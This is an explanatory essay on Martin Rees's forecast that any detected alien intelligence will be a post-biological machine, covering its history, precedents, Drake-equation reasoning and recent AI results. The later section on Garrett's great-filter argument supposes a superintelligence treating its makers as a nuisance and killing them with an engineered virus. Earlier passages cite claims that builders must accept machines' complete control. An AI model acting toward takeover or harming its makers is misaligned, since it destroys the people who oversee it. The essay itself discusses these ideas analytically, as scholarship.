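# Martin Rees's forecast that detected alien intelligence will be post-biological machines

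## What did Martin Rees predict, and who had said it before him?

The British cosmologist Martin Rees has forecast that if astronomers ever detect an intelligence beyond Earth, it will very probably be a machine rather than a living creature. He made the forecast several times in 2015 and has repeated it since. He reasons that humans have had advanced technology only briefly and may soon build machines that think better than they do, while those machines and their successors could last for billions of years. If other planets have a similar history, astronomers are much more likely to detect the machines than the beings who first built them.

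Rees, born in 1942, is an emeritus professor at Cambridge and was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010. Newspapers that reported his forecast called him the Astronomer Royal. That post was created in 1675 to help sailors find their longitude at sea. It is now honorary, and its holder advises the monarch on astronomical matters (British government, *First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, 2025). Rees held it from 1995 until 2025, when the space physicist Michele Dougherty succeeded him.

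SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly looks for radio or light signals that nature would not produce. Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, wrote in *The True Nature of Aliens* that the field assumes any technically sophisticated species will eventually develop signalling technology, whatever its body is like. Searchers therefore spend their time on equipment and lists of target stars, and seldom ask what sort of thing would be sending the signal, which is the question Rees's forecast addresses.

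The usual word for the kind of intelligence Rees predicts is "post-biological", though he more often writes "inorganic" or "electronic". The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), defined a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. "Post-biological" implies that living beings came first and built thinking machines, which then became the dominant intelligence. A robotic probe still controlled by a living species does not meet the definition.

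One piece of arithmetic comes up throughout the subject. The Drake equation, named after the American astronomer Frank Drake, estimates how many technological civilisations the galaxy holds at a given time:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

Here $R_*$ is the rate at which suitable stars form, $f_p$ is the fraction of them with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears ($f_l$), the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges ($f_i$), and the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology ($f_c$). The last factor, $L$, is how long a technological civilisation lasts. Nobody knows its value. Dick pointed out that humanity is the only known case, and that it shows only that $L$ can be at least 100 years, counting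 from the invention of radio. Drake and Carl Sagan generally put $L$ near a million years. The value matters a great deal to Rees because a civilisation that continues as machines may last far longer than one that ends with its living members.

### The statements of 2015

The website Edge's annual question for 2015 asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Rees's answer, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), was nearly all about Earth. He wrote that few experts doubt machines will surpass human abilities, but they disagree about how fast, and the cautious ones expect it to take centuries rather than decades. He argued that living brains face chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power that computers do not. He turned to aliens only near the end, writing that life on planets around stars older than the Sun could have had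 a head start, in which case aliens probably left the organic stage long ago. He did not yet connect this with what a telescope might detect.

In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, published in the Telegraph on 23 May 2015, Rees returned to the post-human future. He warned that scientists are "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers, and that nobody can predict the path of technology several decades ahead. The warning concerns dates and particular inventions, and his forecast about aliens depends on neither, although it runs to billions of years. For the forecast to hold, thinking machines must arrive within a period that is short compared with a billion years, and a few thousand years either way would make little difference.

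Rees gave the forecast in its familiar form two weeks later, in a talk at the Cheltenham Science Festival. Knapton (2015), in *Astronomer Royal*, reported it for the Telegraph on 6 June. Rees said he was "not holding my breath" for a sign of alien life, but that a SETI signal, if one came, would be "far more likely" to come from a machine than from an organic creature. He also gave a reason that had been secondary in the Edge essay. He said machines will probably be the dominant intelligence within a few centuries because they can spread beyond Earth more easily and will do most of the exploring there anyway.

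Rees gave the fullest version in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), which the magazine Nautilus published on 15 October. He was responding to interest in a star whose light flickered so irregularly that some astronomers had begun to wonder whether enormous artificial structures surrounded it. If life began on many planets and evolved on some of them much as it did here, he argued, the key stages would almost certainly not happen at the same time as ours. A planet that lags behind Earth would show no sign of intelligence, while one around an older star might be a billion years ahead. On Earth, inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within only one or two more centuries, and it would then go on evolving for billions of years. We would therefore be most unlikely to "catch" an alien intelligence in the brief period when it was still organic.

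In Nautilus, Rees was less definite about the machines' world than the title suggests. His forecast allows for the living beings who started the process to be still on their home planet or long extinct. "Civilisation" might be the wrong word, since the thing detected could be a single integrated mind. Rees also allowed that the post-humans who travel between stars could be organic creatures that had defeated death or learned to hibernate, which is an exception to the title's claim, though he did not dwell on it. He thought few people would bet on more than a 1 percent chance that the search would succeed.

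Prospect magazine printed an extract from Rees's 23 November lecture at Oxford as *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015). In it, he said machines were likely to gain dominance on Earth, after decades or perhaps centuries. He was less sure about the present century, when he expected robots to transform the economy but thought they might turn out to be "idiot savants". The extract contains no forecast about aliens.

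Rees last stated the forecast that year in *Breakthrough Listen*, an Edge piece of 26 December about the ten-year search of that name. The investor Yuri Milner had started paying for the search that year, and it used radio telescopes at Green Bank in the United States and Parkes in Australia. Rees presented the forecast as a clue for planning such searches, but his practical advice was conventional. He would look first at Earth-like planets around long-lived stars, as one looks for lost keys under the lamp-post. Yet he expected advanced machines to prefer open space to planets, so by his own account they are probably not where he would look first.

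Rees repeated whole sentences across these texts, and according to a note under the Nautilus essay, parts of it had appeared elsewhere. The 2015 texts are best read as one argument that he published several times with small changes, and the repetition adds no evidence for it.

### What he has said since

In late 2016 the philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus, listed Rees, Paul Davies, Steven Dick and Seth Shostak among those who shared her view that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be postbiological. Her article was titled *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*. In April 2017 Rees told The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that his guess was "some sort of electronic entity".

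Rees applied the idea to the Drake equation in an October 2021 article for The Conversation, which drew on a 2018 talk at a Breakthrough Listen conference. An organic civilisation may last for millennia at most, but its "electronic diaspora" could continue for billions of years. With that longer lifetime in the equation, the galaxy may hold more civilisations than people had supposed, and most of them would be artificial.

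Rees then wrote *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2023) with the astrophysicist Mario Livio for Scientific American. The article added a reply to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens although the galaxy is old enough for them to have spread across it. Rees and Livio argued that machines that design their own successors might live quietly, because they are free of the natural selection that favours aggression and expansion. This could explain why we see none, even though machines that last for billions of years would seem to make the puzzle worse. They closed with three conjectures about whatever SETI might find: it will not be organic, it will not have stayed on its home planet, and humans will not be able to understand its motives. Rees gave much the same list in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, an editorial for the SETI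 League, a society of amateur and professional searchers.

Rees's wording has changed over the years. In 2015 he measured the history of technological civilisation in centuries, and by 2021 in "millennia (at most)". He gave humans "one or two more centuries" in 2015, and the same span in 2023. He wrote "very likely" in Nautilus, but the closing list of his article with Livio has an unqualified "will not", although the body of that article keeps the older "far more likely". The hedged wording is the better one to judge his forecast by.

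His most recent comments do not address machine intelligence. In November, Fox (2026) reported in *Martin Rees* that Rees, at 84, believes evidence of simple life beyond Earth could emerge within 10 to 20 years but is less optimistic about finding intelligent civilisations.

### Three claims that reports run together

Rees has been making three separate claims, and each could be true while the others were false.

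- **Takeover on Earth.** Machines will overtake humans within a few centuries.
- **The forecast about aliens.** If a search detects an intelligence, it will probably be a machine.
- **Poor odds of a detection.** The search will probably find nothing.

The takeover is a prediction about Earth alone, and later events will show whether it is right. The forecast about aliens draws on it, because Earth is the only example anyone has of where technology leads, but either could be true without the other. Humans might permanently ban thinking machines while many other species build them, or might build them and prove to be the exception. The claim about poor odds has no bearing on what a detected alien would be like, but it does show how much the forecast commits Rees to. Someone who gives the search a 1 percent chance of success, and says that a success would almost certainly reveal a machine, mostly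 expects to find nothing. Both that figure and the "few percent" that Rees attributed to optimists in December 2015 are impressions of what informed people would bet, not results of a calculation.

Journalists dropped the "if" from Rees's forecast. According to the summary line above the Cheltenham report, Rees told the festival that first contact "will be through robots", and the South African paper TimesLIVE picked up the story under the headline *ET is likely to be a robot* (2015). The Independent's headline for Sulleyman's report (2017), *Robots created by aliens will conquer space ahead of humans*, was less accurate still. It describes a race between alien machines and people, but in the quotations below it, Rees says that humanity's own robots will make the journeys that are too long for human bodies, and separately guesses that a detected alien would be electronic.

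### Who had said it before

The fear of a machine takeover on Earth is much older than computers. Dick quotes Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". The idea had been extended to aliens by 1966 at the latest, when Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway published a book on extraterrestrial intelligence. They argued that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their complete control. The only alternative they saw was to keep the automata stupid and regularly destroy them or wipe their memories. According to Dick, a book on intelligent life that Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published the same year completely overshadowed theirs. It had a general last chapter on artificial intelligence but discussed living aliens nearly everywhere else. SETI then spent some forty years looking for biological beings.

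Much of the vocabulary comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity had been usurped by its "own artificial progeny", and he expected machines as complex as people within a century. Moravec was writing about the future of the Earth, so he is a precedent only for the claim that machines will take over. Dick applied the idea to alien civilisations. He reasoned that any society able to raise its intelligence will do so or be left behind, and that many civilisations would be far older than ours. He concluded that only about one civilisation in a million is still biological. His argument predates the Nautilus article by twelve years and contains nearly everything in Rees's forecast, including the warning that ordinary radio searches may be badly suited to finding machine intelligence.

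Dick in turn named the physicist Paul Davies (1995) and Shostak (1998) among those who had raised the possibility earlier. In his book *The Eerie Silence* (2010), as quoted on Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes*, Davies thought it "very likely—in fact inevitable" that biological intelligence is a passing phase. Rees credits him by name in Nautilus. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, Shostak (2009) warned a congress of astronautical engineers and scientists that SETI might be chasing "a very short-lived prey", since a species that invents the means to communicate soon develops synthetic intelligence. He put the gap at a few hundred years at most, according to *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), an article about the journal version of his paper, and concluded that any aliens we detect will be machines. Shostak made this forecast five years before Rees and hedged it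 less.

Shostak has bet cups of coffee that SETI will find aliens, whether or not they are machines. At a lecture in Bremen in about 2003, he bet everyone in the audience a Starbucks coffee that it would happen within two dozen years, by 2027, as Steve Mirsky recounted in *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out* (2018). He later told The Debrief, for *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens*, that the date was 2036, by which time faster computers should have let astronomers examine about a million star systems. He said it was his gut feeling that a million would be enough. The nearest he came to a wager on machines was a remark at a 2016 conference, reported by Wall (2016) in *Electronic E.T.*, that he was "willing to bet" that analogues of ourselves are not the majority of the intelligence in the universe, but he named no stake or date. He and Rees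 agree about what a signal would come from but disagree about whether one is coming, and Rees thinks few people would bet on it.

### What Rees added

The central idea was not Rees's. Apart from bringing it an audience, he mostly contributed restraint. Shostak's argument in 2010 relied on specific dates. He expected ordinary computers to have the processing power of a human brain by 2040, and a machine more intelligent than all of humanity combined to follow within five years of the first machine with human ability. Rees's argument holds even if every such date is wrong by centuries. He also said, when making the forecast, that the search was unlikely to succeed, which people who work in SETI have less reason to do.

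In September 2015, between the Cheltenham talk and the Nautilus essay, Rees and Davies chaired a three-day symposium north of London on exoplanets and post-biological intelligence, funded by the John Templeton Foundation. A dozen researchers spoke, and seven of them wrote up their talks for the collection that Shostak introduced. Not all of them described machines. The chemist Steven Benner argued that a species able to travel between stars would almost certainly have learned to rewrite its own genes, and would at the very least have altered its biochemistry to survive the radiation on the way. Such a traveller would have escaped Darwinian evolution but would still be made of organic molecules, so detecting one would prove Rees's forecast wrong.

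## Why would a detected intelligence more likely be a machine?

Benner's traveller had escaped Darwinian evolution without becoming a machine, and Rees needs reasons to think this outcome is rarer than becoming one. He gave them most fully in *Nautilus*, and they can be summarized in five steps.

1. Living brains have chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power, and computers do not share those limits. (Physics and biology.)
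2. Technology changes far faster than Darwinian evolution, so machines soon overtake the brains that designed them. (Extrapolation from Earth.)
3. Machines can thrive in space, where living bodies struggle to survive. (Mostly physics.)
4. Civilisations on different planets do not develop in step, and life around an older star may have a head start of a billion years or more. (Astronomy, with the assumption that life elsewhere followed a similar course.)
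5. Someone who looks at a random moment is therefore unlikely to catch a civilisation in its biological phase, while living beings still run it. (Arithmetic, with the assumption that machines take over and then last.)

Rees thinks human brains may already be close to their limits. Dick noted that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. Computers have limits too, such as heat and the speed of light, but engineers can join many of them together without the restrictions that a skull and digestive system place on a brain. So a machine more intelligent than any brain is possible, although this does not show that anyone will build one.

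Rees bases this expectation on the pace of technology on Earth. Even if the change from biological to machine intelligence takes centuries, he argued, that is an instant compared with the time natural selection took to produce humans, and less than a millionth of the time still ahead. The comparison is fair for Earth, but one planet cannot show how often intelligent species elsewhere make the same change. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, argued that almost all ideas about aliens project human biology, history and psychology onto them. Rees's aliens also repeat human history, including a stage that humans have not yet reached. Djorgovski does think that artificial intelligence may give some insight into advanced aliens, because it is effectively an alien intelligence that people have made.

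Machines are better suited than living beings to travel between stars. A colony of living beings would need life support, medical care, heavy shielding and a working society for the whole journey. A machine can be small and lie dormant for thousands of years, and its builders can send enough of them to succeed even if most fail. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculated that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy of the sunlight that reaches one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. The probe would travel 100 light years in about 10,000 years and cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. But Ivliev expects such probes to carry genomes and embryos too, so a search might find a machine that was preserving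 a living species rather than one that had replaced it.

Astronomers have estimated how many planets could have had a head start on Earth. *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* found that Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are on average 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that about three quarters of them are older than ours. Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004), in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, found that 75 percent of the stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to complex life are older than the Sun. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) put the figure at 77 percent, but its older stars were on average 3.13 billion years older than the Sun, compared with about one billion in the 2004 model. The lead is larger mainly because, in the newer model, old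 stars poor in heavy elements form habitable planets more readily.

Planets a billion years older than Earth are therefore common in our galaxy. That age difference is only an upper limit on a civilisation's lead over us, since intelligence may have taken longer to appear there than on Earth, or may never have appeared. The age difference also disappears at great distances, because astronomers see remote planets as they were when the light left them. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) estimated a mean age of 7 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars in the nearby universe, but only 1.7 billion for all rocky planets in the observable universe as we would see them now.

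None of this shows that machines take over or that they last once they have, both of which Rees assumed. In 2015 he wrote that inorganic intelligence "will then persist" for billions of years, which he and Livio softened in Scientific American to "might then persist". *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible outcomes for a species that builds artificial intelligence: the species keeps control of it as a helper, the two continue side by side, or the artificial intelligence takes over and makes biology insignificant. Rees's argument holds only if takeovers are reasonably common, though they need not be universal.

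### Dick's fuller version

Dick tried to supply a reason for the takeover. His argument of 2003 has three premises:

- The oldest extraterrestrial intelligences could be several billion years old.
- A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
- In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence. Cultural evolution here means change in what a society knows and can make, as opposed to change in its genes.

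Dick worked out the maximum age from the history of the universe. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, and intelligence took very roughly five billion years to evolve on Earth. The first intelligence anywhere could therefore have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago.

Dick was less sure how long civilisations last, a lifetime written as $L$. An asteroid or comet impact bad enough to end a civilisation might occur every 300,000 years, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. If no civilisation can survive such events, $L$ is at most tens of millions of years. It could approach billions if a civilisation learned to overcome the catastrophes, or if a self-sufficient part of it had moved into space. Biological beings might do either, so a long lifetime does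 not in itself favour machines, and Dick's case for them depends on his premise about cultural evolution.

Dick supported that premise with his Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures change mainly because societies try to know more and think better, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Genetic engineering could raise intelligence too, but he thought the brain's structure would limit the gains, so he expected artificial intelligence to matter more.

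The principle is a proposal, and Dick acknowledged that it has little support. He said that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of how culture evolves, and that without one nobody can predict even humanity's near future. He also assumed that machines can match human minds. With those assumptions, he tabulated what a search would face for different values of $L$, counted from the start of the electronic computer age. On Earth, that nearly coincided with the start of radio.

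| Lifetime $L$ | Stage of the civilisation | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but near our level, so radio and light searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of machine and living being | Searchers need a mix of techniques |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct contact by radio or light is unlikely |

Humanity is near the boundary between the top two rows. Dick's estimate that one civilisation in a million is biological follows from the bottom row. He divided a biological phase of about a thousand years by the billion years that intelligence has had to develop. The result depends heavily on those two round numbers. If civilisations typically last a million years in all, as Drake and Sagan supposed, the same division gives one in a thousand. The estimate also assumes that every civilisation becomes postbiological. Dick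 concluded more cautiously, describing "the real possibility—perhaps amounting to probability" of a postbiological universe.

### Why a detection favours the long-lived

Dick's division gives the share of civilisations that are biological at a given time. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, worked out how civilisations' lifetimes affect which ones are likely to be detected. They compared the problem to a walk through an old forest. Trees that live more than 1,000 years might be 1 percent of all the trees that ever grow there but 10 percent of those standing on the day of the visit, because they stand for so long.

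Their model starts with an exponential distribution of lifetimes, in which short lifetimes are common and long ones increasingly rare:

$$p(L) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the mean lifetime. They chose this form for its simplicity, and found that it describes the survival of families of organisms in the fossil record reasonably well. If the chance of detecting an intelligence is proportional to how long it lasts, the lifetimes of the detected ones follow a different curve:

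$$p(L \mid \text{detected}) = \frac{L}{\tau^2}\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

The mean of this second distribution is $2\tau$, so detected intelligences last on average twice as long as intelligences in general, whatever the value of $\tau$.

Kipping and colleagues had to estimate the mean lifetime $\tau$ from a single piece of evidence, that humanity has been detectable for some time and still is. They combined this with a starting assumption that favours no particular timescale and an upper limit on $\tau$. If that limit is more than about 2.68 times humanity's present age, the first intelligence we detect is more likely than not to be older than ours. Counting humanity's age from the invention of radio, the limit only has to exceed about 270 years, which is a weak requirement. Wright (2021), in *SETI in 2020*, a review of the year's research, wrote that the work had "rigorously justified" what the field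 already expected.

The result depends on how rare long-lived signals are. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) replaced the exponential curve with a power law, in which the probability of a lifetime $L$ is proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$. They had in mind signals such as radio transmissions, which take more energy the longer they last. When $\alpha$ is 2, each tenfold increase in lifetime makes signals ten times rarer but ten times more likely to be detected, so the two effects cancel. When $\alpha$ is 3, each tenfold increase makes signals a hundred times rarer, so most of those detected would be short-lived. Balbi and Grimaldi calculated that in this case a detected signal would have a 95 percent chance of lasting less than 20 years. With $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, detections would mostly be of signals that last up to a billion years.

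Even where the selection effect is strong, it favours older intelligences, whether or not they are machines. The model of Kipping and colleagues includes how long an intelligence lasts but not what it is made of, so the effect would favour a biological species that survived for a billion years as much as a machine that lasted as long. Rees's forecast therefore also depends on the assumption that most long-lived intelligences are machines.

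An old trace of technology need not come from a long-lived mind, whether living or artificial. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated a million such traces, or technosignatures, within 1,000 light years of Earth. They assumed that every order of magnitude of duration up to a billion years was equally likely, and found that most of the traces detectable today were very long-lasting. But they stressed that a trace's duration is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilisation behind it. The walls of Cuzco, for example, are among the most durable structures on Earth, but a fairly short-lived culture built them. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) likewise argued that technology can outlive its creators and even its host star. A detection might therefore reveal an ancient device that no living or artificial mind still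 controls.

### The odds for a machine

Rees's 2021 article in The Conversation supplied the premise about machines by changing the last factor of the Drake equation. He noted that earlier estimates of how long a civilisation sends out signals ran from 1,000 to 100 million years. He replaced that single lifetime with two, a short one for the organic civilisation and a far longer one for its electronic descendants. He gave no formula, but the change is easy to write down. Let $\Gamma$ stand for the first six factors multiplied together, which is the rate at which technological civilisations appear, and let $f_m$ be the fraction of them that go on to a machine phase. Then

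$$N_{\text{bio}} = \Gamma L_{\text{bio}}, \qquad N_{\text{machine}} = \Gamma f_m L_{\text{machine}}, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{machine}}}{N_{\text{bio}}} = f_m\,\frac{L_{\text{machine}}}{L_{\text{bio}}}$$

The rate $\Gamma$, which contains nearly all the unknowns about planets and the origin of life, drops out of the ratio. Someone can therefore think civilisations are extremely rare and still accept Rees's forecast.

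A detected intelligence can be far more likely to be a machine even if few civilisations produce one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 civilisations arise over the history of the galaxy. Each has a biological phase of 1,000 years, and only one goes on to a machine phase of a billion years. The biological phases total 100,000 years, so if an observer finds an intelligence at a random moment, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that it is the machine. With these lifetimes, the odds would be even only if one civilisation in a million reached the machine phase.

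The example also shows why the forecast is little help in predicting whether a search will succeed. The machine phase fills a tenth of the galaxy's roughly ten billion years, and all the biological phases together fill one part in 100,000, so a look at a random time would usually find nothing. The forecast doesn't depend on most civilisations surviving, either. In the interview that Fox reported in November 2026, Rees wondered whether humans will "snuff ourselves out" within 100 years, before any post-humans exist. In the example, even if 99 civilisations out of 100 did that, the machine would still be by far the more likely find.

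*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) made a similar comparison using ranges instead of single values. The paper drew 100,000 random sets of values and calculated the Drake equation for biological and artificial intelligences with each. Artificial intelligences faced an extra hurdle because someone must first build them, but their median lifetime was a million years, compared with a thousand for biological ones. Artificial intelligence dominated the galaxy in 48.2 percent of cases, or about three-quarters of those with any intelligence. Biological intelligence dominated in 15.7 percent, and 36.1 percent had neither.

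Those percentages depend heavily on a counting rule. De Visscher classed the galaxy as artificial whenever both machines and living civilisations were present, on the grounds that machines would spread faster. In another version of the simulation, living civilisations had the same range of lifetimes as machines and were about 100 times as numerous, yet under this rule 48.0 percent of cases still counted as artificial and 29.1 percent as biological. The simulation supports Rees's forecast less strongly than its headline figure suggests, because it partly assumes that machines dominate.

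The 100-civilisation example also makes two unstated assumptions. The first is that no biological phase lasts very long. If one of the other 99 civilisations stayed biological for a billion years, perhaps because it kept artificial intelligence as a helper, the odds would drop from 10,000 to 1 to about even. The second is that living beings and machines are equally easy to detect. If a machine civilisation were 10,000 times harder to detect than a living one, the odds would again be even, and Rees expects the machines to live far from planets and perhaps very quietly.

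## Do machines replace or outlast the living beings that build them?

The 10,000-to-1 odds in the 100-civilisation example came from two invented lifetimes, 1,000 years for a living civilisation and a billion years for its machines. Earth is the only place where anyone can check these numbers, and so far it offers some evidence about how long a living civilisation lasts but almost none about how long its machines would.

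### How soon machines overtake people

In 2015 Rees predicted that machines would overtake humans in "one or two more centuries." Eleven years later, that estimate looks too long, at least for mathematics and software.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

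Another AI company, OpenAI, had announced three results from its models on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The first settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The third dealt with the mathematical foundations of the theory of quarks. On 4 November, OpenAI reported that an autonomous system had found and confirmed 948 security flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system and written fixes for them.

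Machines have not overtaken people at everything. On the same day as the Riemann proof, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do best where a computer can check the answer, as in proofs and code, because developers can then train them on automatic feedback.

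An older objection is that computers cannot think creatively. Mind Matters' *Astronomer*, a response to Rees's 2021 article, argued that computers only compute, while creative thinking is largely non-computational. On this view, alien machines would have no ideas of their own and would repeat their makers' programs indefinitely. Later results count heavily against this. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had solved the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. The model worked autonomously, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, one mathematician said that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. That is a fair criticism of the missing credit and perhaps of the proof's originality,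 but the problem had remained unsolved even after those ideas were published.

In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the direction of the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Someone could define creativity so that nothing a computer does counts, but then the word would no longer describe what machines can achieve, and Rees's argument depends only on what they can achieve.

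Mind Matters also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones, and the theorem applies to brains as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

If Earth is typical, machines may overtake a species at much of its intellectual work within about two centuries of its inventing radio. Shortening the biological phase from 1,000 years to 200 in the 100-civilisation example raises the odds in favour of machines from 10,000-to-1 to 50,000-to-1. That is a modest gain for such a large change in the timetable, and it only follows if the overtaken species also disappears or hands over control, neither of which has happened on Earth.

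### Living without people

To have a long phase of their own, even machines that can prove theorems would have to generate power, mine and refine metals, manufacture chips and replace worn-out parts, all without human workers. People still do this work, and no machine is known to have built a working copy of itself from raw materials. The physical engineering work that OpenAI described in November 2026 helps human engineers with design, circuit boards and simulation. It may bring better machines sooner, but it is far from an industry that maintains itself.

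No one knows how long that would take. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, gave a reason to expect it to take longer than advances in machine intelligence. AI is largely a computational problem, and software can improve with few physical constraints, whereas work in space is limited by energy and materials. Garrett made the comparison to explain why people will be slow to settle other planets, but machines that build factories there face the same limits. In Nautilus, Rees expected small robotic craft to explore the solar system during this century, with large robotic "fabricators" as the next step. His estimate of "one or two more centuries" may be too long for machines that outthink people but about right for machines that can do without them.

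For the machine phase to last a billion years, machines would have to keep making replacements, but no single machine would have to last that long, just as a species can survive the deaths of individual animals. For comparison, Paul Gilster, who writes the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, noted that planners of a proposed interstellar probe want it to return data for a century or more. A billion years is ten million times as long as a century.

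If the machines cannot manage without their makers, the forecast fails even if they are brilliant. Suppose again that 100 civilisations last 1,000 years each, and that one of them builds superior minds in its 200th year which never learn to manage alone. Those minds last 800 years at most. The living phases add up to 99,200 years, so the odds are now more than 100 to 1 that a detected intelligence is alive. The results of 2026 are evidence that machines can be intelligent, but Rees's billions of years depend on their being independent.

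### Must such machines arise at all?

In the International Journal of Astrobiology, the theologian Ted Peters has questioned whether evolution must lead to post-biological intelligence. There is no good evidence that it must, and only one of the vast number of species that have evolved on Earth builds computers. Peters's doubt seriously weakens Dick's estimate that only one civilisation in a million is still biological, because Dick assumed that every long-lived civilisation becomes post-biological. It weakens Rees's forecast less, because in the 100-civilisation example the forecast holds as long as more than one civilisation in a million produces self-sustaining machines.

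Gilster raised a doubt about an earlier stage, the emergence of living beings able to build machines. Nobody knows how often life begins on other worlds, and even if life is widespread, technology may not be. He invited Centauri Dreams readers to imagine a universe "teeming with lichen and pond scum". If civilisations are rare, we are less likely to detect a signal, but the odds that a detected intelligence is a machine stay the same. If Earth has the only technology in the galaxy, a search of the galaxy will find nothing and the forecast will never be tested.

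### Would the machines last?

Garrett mainly argues that AI may end civilisations before any long machine phase can begin. AI would then be a form of the "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a visible, spacefaring civilisation. Rival groups would turn AI into weapons before it was superintelligent, and automated decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. If a civilisation survived that stage, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. A species spread over several planets could survive such a disaster on one, but Garrett expects AI to arrive long before that kind of settlement. Almost all technical civilisations would then collapse within 100 to 200 years.

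Garrett put this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 suitable planets a year, and an optimistic value for the factors covering life, intelligence and technology is another 0.1. The number of civilisations transmitting at any time is then

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

which gives one or two for the whole galaxy. So small a number fits the failure of searches to find anything. It fits many other explanations equally well, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the living factors many orders of magnitude lower.

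A nuclear war that destroyed both people and computers would prevent the machine phase that Rees forecasts, whereas a superintelligence that killed its makers and survived would begin it. Garrett says that AI may need the support of a living civilisation, but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. He adds that post-biological civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. If so, a superintelligence that outlived its makers would be the kind of intelligence that Rees expects astronomers to find. Garrett's filter eliminates the machines only if they are destroyed along with their makers or soon after.

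The filter would also have to be nearly perfect. At Garrett's optimistic rate, one new civilisation appears each century. If each lasts 200 years, two exist at a time. If one civilisation in five million leaves behind machines that last a billion years, there are on average two machine civilisations as well, and the odds are even. Any higher rate of survival favours the machines. These averages don't show whether a filter that strict exists, but a filter that stops 99.99 percent would not change Rees's conclusion.

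Ivliev answers Garrett along similar lines, accepting that the danger is real but arguing that a civilisation that gets past the threshold of both AI and autonomous industry could send out quiet probes or archives with little effort, and that it is hard to explain why none would. Ivliev also rejects Popov's suggestion that AI would make civilisations too rational to bother with expansion. He argues that what is rational depends on the goal, and that spreading out would help preserve knowledge or reduce the risk of extinction.

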